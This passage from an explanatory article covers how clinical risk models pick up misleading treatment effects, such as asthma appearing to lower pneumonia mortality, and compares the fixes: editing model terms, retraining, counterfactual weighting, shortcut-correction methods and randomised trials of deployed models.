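| Redraw the term | Whatever the editor chooses | The editor knows how dangerous asthma is |
| Drop asthma and retrain | 10.8% | No other input is related to asthma |
| Retrain without asthmatic patients | 11% | Asthmatic patients would otherwise fare like everyone else |
| Relabel asthmatic patients as deaths | 100% | Overestimating their risk does no harm |

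None of these repairs produces the correct figure of 20% unless the editor already knows it. The editor would have to change the gap between the two asthma scores from −0.44 to +0.70 on the log-odds scale, and could not work out that number from the records. Relabelling would send every asthmatic patient to hospital, which is safe, but Caruana and colleagues concede that it confuses receiving care with dying.

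Setting the term to zero is the simplest repair. It barely changes the average prediction, because the terms are centred, and it leaves the other terms unchanged.

### Why retraining can move the problem to another feature

Dropping a feature and retraining lets the other terms change. Suppose a linear model predicts the risk of death from asthma (A) and wheezing (W), each of which is 1 or 0:

risk = b₀ + b₁A + b₂W

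Asthma is more common among patients who wheeze, so wheezing partly predicts it:

A = c + dW + remainder

Here d is the share of wheezing patients who have asthma minus the share of other patients who do, and the remainder is unrelated to wheezing. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the model that the algorithm will learn without asthma:

risk = (b₀ + b₁c) + (b₂ + b₁d)W

The coefficient of wheezing changes from b₂ to b₂ + b₁d. Statisticians call the added term b₁d omitted-variable bias. If the model has more inputs, d is the coefficient of wheezing in a regression of asthma on all the remaining inputs.

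For example, a model might be trained on 10,000 patients whose risk is 10%, plus 2 percentage points if they wheeze and minus 6 if they have asthma. Of the 2,000 who wheeze, 60% have asthma, compared with 5% of the other 8,000, so the difference d is 0.55. Retraining the model without asthma changes the coefficient of wheezing from 2 to 2 − 6 × 0.55 = −1.3 points, so wheezing now appears to protect patients.

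| Patients | Number | Original model | Asthma term set to zero | Retrained without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 7,600 | 10% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Wheezing only | 800 | 12% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| Asthma only | 400 | 4% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1,200 | 6% | 11.0% | 8.4% |

The retrained model still predicts a lower risk for most asthmatic patients than for patients with neither condition. It also underestimates the risk for the 800 people who wheeze for other reasons, whose risk the original model estimated correctly. Yet it fits the old records better than the model with the zeroed term, so a developer who compared the two on a held-out test would choose it.

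The pneumonia data included wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of chronic conditions, all of which could stand in for asthma. A flexible model could combine them to predict asthma more accurately than it could from any one alone. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining will change the curves of features correlated with it.

Zeroing a term can also leave part of the pattern in the model. If the original model had split the effect of asthma evenly between terms for asthma and inhaler use, removing the asthma term would remove only half of the effect.

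The same formula explains the asthma pattern, with intensive care as the omitted variable. In the example, asthma raises the risk by 9 points under ordinary care, intensive care lowers it by 14, and 90% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care. If no other patients receive it, the coefficient of asthma is 9 − 14 × 0.9 = −3.6 points, which is the difference between 11% and 7.4%.

### Why adding the treatment may not be enough

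Weld and Bansal suggest adding the missing information instead. They expect that a model retrained with a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient would probably show asthma raising the risk. In the example above, recording intensive care would have this effect because hospitals chose patients for it at random. In practice, doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so recording it might not have the same effect.

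Suppose that intensive care halves every patient's risk, and that a hospital treats 200 asthmatic patients as follows:

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 80 patients, 8 deaths (10%) | 20 patients, 1 death (5%) |
| Severe illness | 20 patients, 8 deaths (40%) | 80 patients, 16 deaths (20%) |
| All | 100 patients, 16 deaths (16%) | 100 patients, 17 deaths (17%) |

A model whose inputs include intensive care but not severity will learn that intensive care makes almost no difference. It will predict a 16% risk of death with ordinary care. If all 200 patients had received ordinary care, 10 of the mild cases and 40 of the severe ones would have died, a risk of 25%.

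A model trained only on patients who did not receive the treatment gives the same wrong answer of 16%. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that restricting the data by treatment is common, citing a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, the machine that adds oxygen to the blood. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

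### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Instead of repairing a predictor, one can build a model that estimates the right quantity from the start, P(Y if treated with t | X). Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) explain how in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*. They assume consistency and no hidden confounding, as Schulam and Saria do, and also positivity, which means that patients of every kind had some chance of receiving the treatment. The pneumonia data fail positivity for treatment at home because every patient was in hospital.

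One method weights the patients who received treatment t:

weight = 1 / P(T = t | X)

In the example, patients with mild cases had an 80% chance of receiving ordinary care, so each of the 80 who received it counts as 1.25 patients. Patients with severe cases had a 20% chance, so each of the 20 counts as five. The weighted data contain 100 mild cases with 10 deaths and 100 severe cases with 40 deaths, which gives the correct 25% risk of death.

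The finished model does not need every feature used to compute the weights. A hospital could use detailed severity records during training and then give doctors a model that takes only age and diagnoses as inputs. But this works only if someone recorded severity. Without those records, every patient would have the same weight and the answer would again be 16%, with no sign that anything was wrong.

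Boyer and colleagues use the same weights to test a model:

error under treatment t = average of weight × (outcome − prediction)²

The weight is zero for anyone who did not receive t. In an unweighted test on these 200 patients, a prediction of 16.5%, their overall death rate, would score best, while in the weighted test for ordinary care, 25% would score best. The weighted test is valid even for a badly designed model, as long as the three conditions hold and the weights are correct.

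Schulam and Saria showed in a simulation how much this can matter. They simulated patients over 24 hours and trained two models to predict, 12 hours in, how each patient would fare. The ordinary model ignored future treatment, while the counterfactual model predicted the outcome without further treatment. When they changed the treatment policy in the training data, the ordinary model's risk scores, which run from 0 to 1, shifted by 0.083 on average, and the counterfactual model's by 0.001. The ordinary model's AUC for identifying patients who would deteriorate untreated fell from 0.853 to 0.832, while the counterfactual model's stayed at 0.872.

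Under a third policy, which broke the method's assumptions, the counterfactual model's scores shifted by 0.128 and its AUC fell to 0.829. The researchers could see this failure in a simulation, but with real dialysis patients they could compare predictions only with what happened under the treatment each patient received.

Newer work deals with patients whom doctors assess repeatedly. A common approach takes a drug's effect from trials and fixes it in the model. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain how this counts part of the drug's benefit twice at a second visit. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts medication, and the pressure falls to 130. The model subtracts the drug's full benefit from the patient's risk and also lowers the risk because of the better reading. The paper's simplest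 correction is to keep using 140, the last reading before treatment.

Fixing a drug's effect also makes predictions less accurate. Ordinary models often associate blood pressure medication with a higher risk, as the New Zealand model did, and this association helps prediction. Sperrin and colleagues therefore combine two models. An ordinary predictor estimates the risk at the first visit, when it can use medication as a sign of illness, and a causal model handles every later change in treatment or risk factors. On the records of 4 million people in the UK, a model that handled risk factors purely causally had a calibration error of 0.005, and the combined model reduced this to 0.001. These figures suggest that the predictions are accurate, but researchers cannot use records to confirm what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive. The method also depends on a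 correct causal diagram.

A causal model can be transparent too. In *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, Kim and Bastani (2019) train an opaque model to estimate each person's outcome with and without treatment. They then train a transparent model on these estimates, as though everyone had taken part in a trial. An expert can check the transparent model for signs that the no-confounding assumption has failed.

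These methods are not yet the norm. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) reports that much of the deployed AI for forecasting the course of a disease still predicts outcomes under observed care.

### How well do shortcut corrections work?

An image classifier has no asthma term to edit, so researchers have developed other ways to make a network stop using a shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared five of them:

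- **DFR** retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of images in which the shortcut and the class are unrelated.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups of images with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction for the shortcut in the network's activations, much as TCAV does, and removes it from every image's activations.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
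- **CFKD** alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers used four datasets with a strengthened or artificial shortcut, each in two versions, and the ovarian follicle images with their natural one. In the version with the stronger correlation, the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of the images. The table gives the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut, for six of the nine tests:

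| Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51% | 52% | 61% | 79% | 80% | 95% |
| Watermark opacity | 51% | 58% | 56% | 66% | 69% | 80% |
| Gender, when predicting blond hair | 73% | 73% | 73% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| Hospital's colour tint, stronger correlation | 55% | 63% | 73% | 72% | 81% | 79% |
| Hospital's colour tint, weaker correlation | 75% | 82% | 81% | 82% | 75% | 75% |
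| Follicle size | 73% | 83% | 79% | 77% | 80% | 84% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests. It did not help with the weaker colour tint, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Only Group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average in all nine, though often only slightly.

CFKD had an advantage in the comparison because its teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data. A developer with only biased data could not train such a network and would need a human expert instead. DFR had to reuse images from the original training, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Bender also helped to invent CFKD.

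The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, they got usable ones in only five of the nine tests, and the corrections usually worked less well. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the rarest combinations had only two images each for this purpose. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels reduced average accuracy from 73% to 69%.

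All five methods depend on someone knowing the right answer, whether it comes from labels for the shortcut or a teacher's judgment. They also assume that the shortcut is irrelevant to the task, but asthma is relevant to pneumonia, and the recorded deaths already reflect the treatment patients received. Balancing the pneumonia data so that asthma and death were unrelated would teach a model that asthma makes no difference, much like setting the asthma term to zero. The model still wouldn't show the risk that patients with asthma would face without intensive care.

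### Should a known error stay in use?

Lasko and colleagues object to hand-editing because the edited model still addresses the wrong question. Schulam and Saria similarly trace the asthma problem to a "deeper limitation" of supervised learning, which captures the effects of past treatment decisions wherever they occur. An edit corrects only the term that someone noticed. It may also remove the clearest warning that the data are unsuitable, leaving later readers with a model in which every curve looks sensible.

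Better data may not exist. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect unbiased data, so developers have to use the data they have. Kim and Bastani wrote in 2019 that manual correction by an expert was the only way to fix causal errors found in a trained model.

The objection is correct that an edit achieves little, but that does not justify leaving a known error in use. The direction of the error is often clear. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) explains that a model that ignores an effective treatment will underestimate the untreated risk. If intensive care explains the asthma pattern, raising the prediction from 7.4% to 10.8% brings it closer to the 20% risk under ordinary care, although it is still only about half that figure.

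A safer response would be to stop using the model for asthmatic patients and let doctors decide whether to admit them. This avoids inventing a number. It also suits a model trained without asthmatic patients, which has no evidence about them. Neither response helps patients with diabetes or any other condition whose distorted risk looks plausible.

Whoever edits a model should also record the change and the reason for it, because retraining on new records will bring the pattern back if hospitals go on giving asthmatic patients intensive care.

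### What a trial of the deployed model can settle

A held-out test can't show whether an edit was right, because its records reflect the old treatment policy. In 1997 the pneumonia researchers proposed a trial that would give the model to some doctors at random. This kind of trial measures whether patients do better when their doctors have the model, without anyone having to estimate the untreated risk or list the hidden causes. The result also reflects how doctors respond to the model, since they may overrule a dangerous prediction or may correct very little, as in the care-management programme.

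This differs from a trial of a treatment. According to van Geloven and colleagues, ordinary predictive methods can estimate risk under each treatment only from randomised treatment trials, which are often small and admit only certain patients. Even a perfect estimate of those risks would not show how doctors will use it.

A trial of the model can still miss harm to a small group. If each arm has 2,000 patients and 5% have asthma, each arm will have 100 asthmatic patients. Twelve deaths among those whose doctors used the model and seven among the others could easily be due to chance, and a benefit to everyone else could hide the extra deaths in the overall result. The researchers would have to plan a separate analysis of asthmatic patients and recruit many more of them. The result would also apply only to the version they tested, not to a substantially edited or retrained one.

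Where a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes compare patients just above a treatment threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. This becomes harder when developers keep updating the model, because earlier patients' outcomes then affect later patients' scores. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes recalculating the scores patients would have received under earlier versions and comparing patients whose recalculated scores are similar. The method estimates the effect of the treatment that the score triggers, at a given level of risk. Researchers would learn little from it about an asthmatic patient whose score was far below the threshold, the patient most likely to be sent home by mistake.
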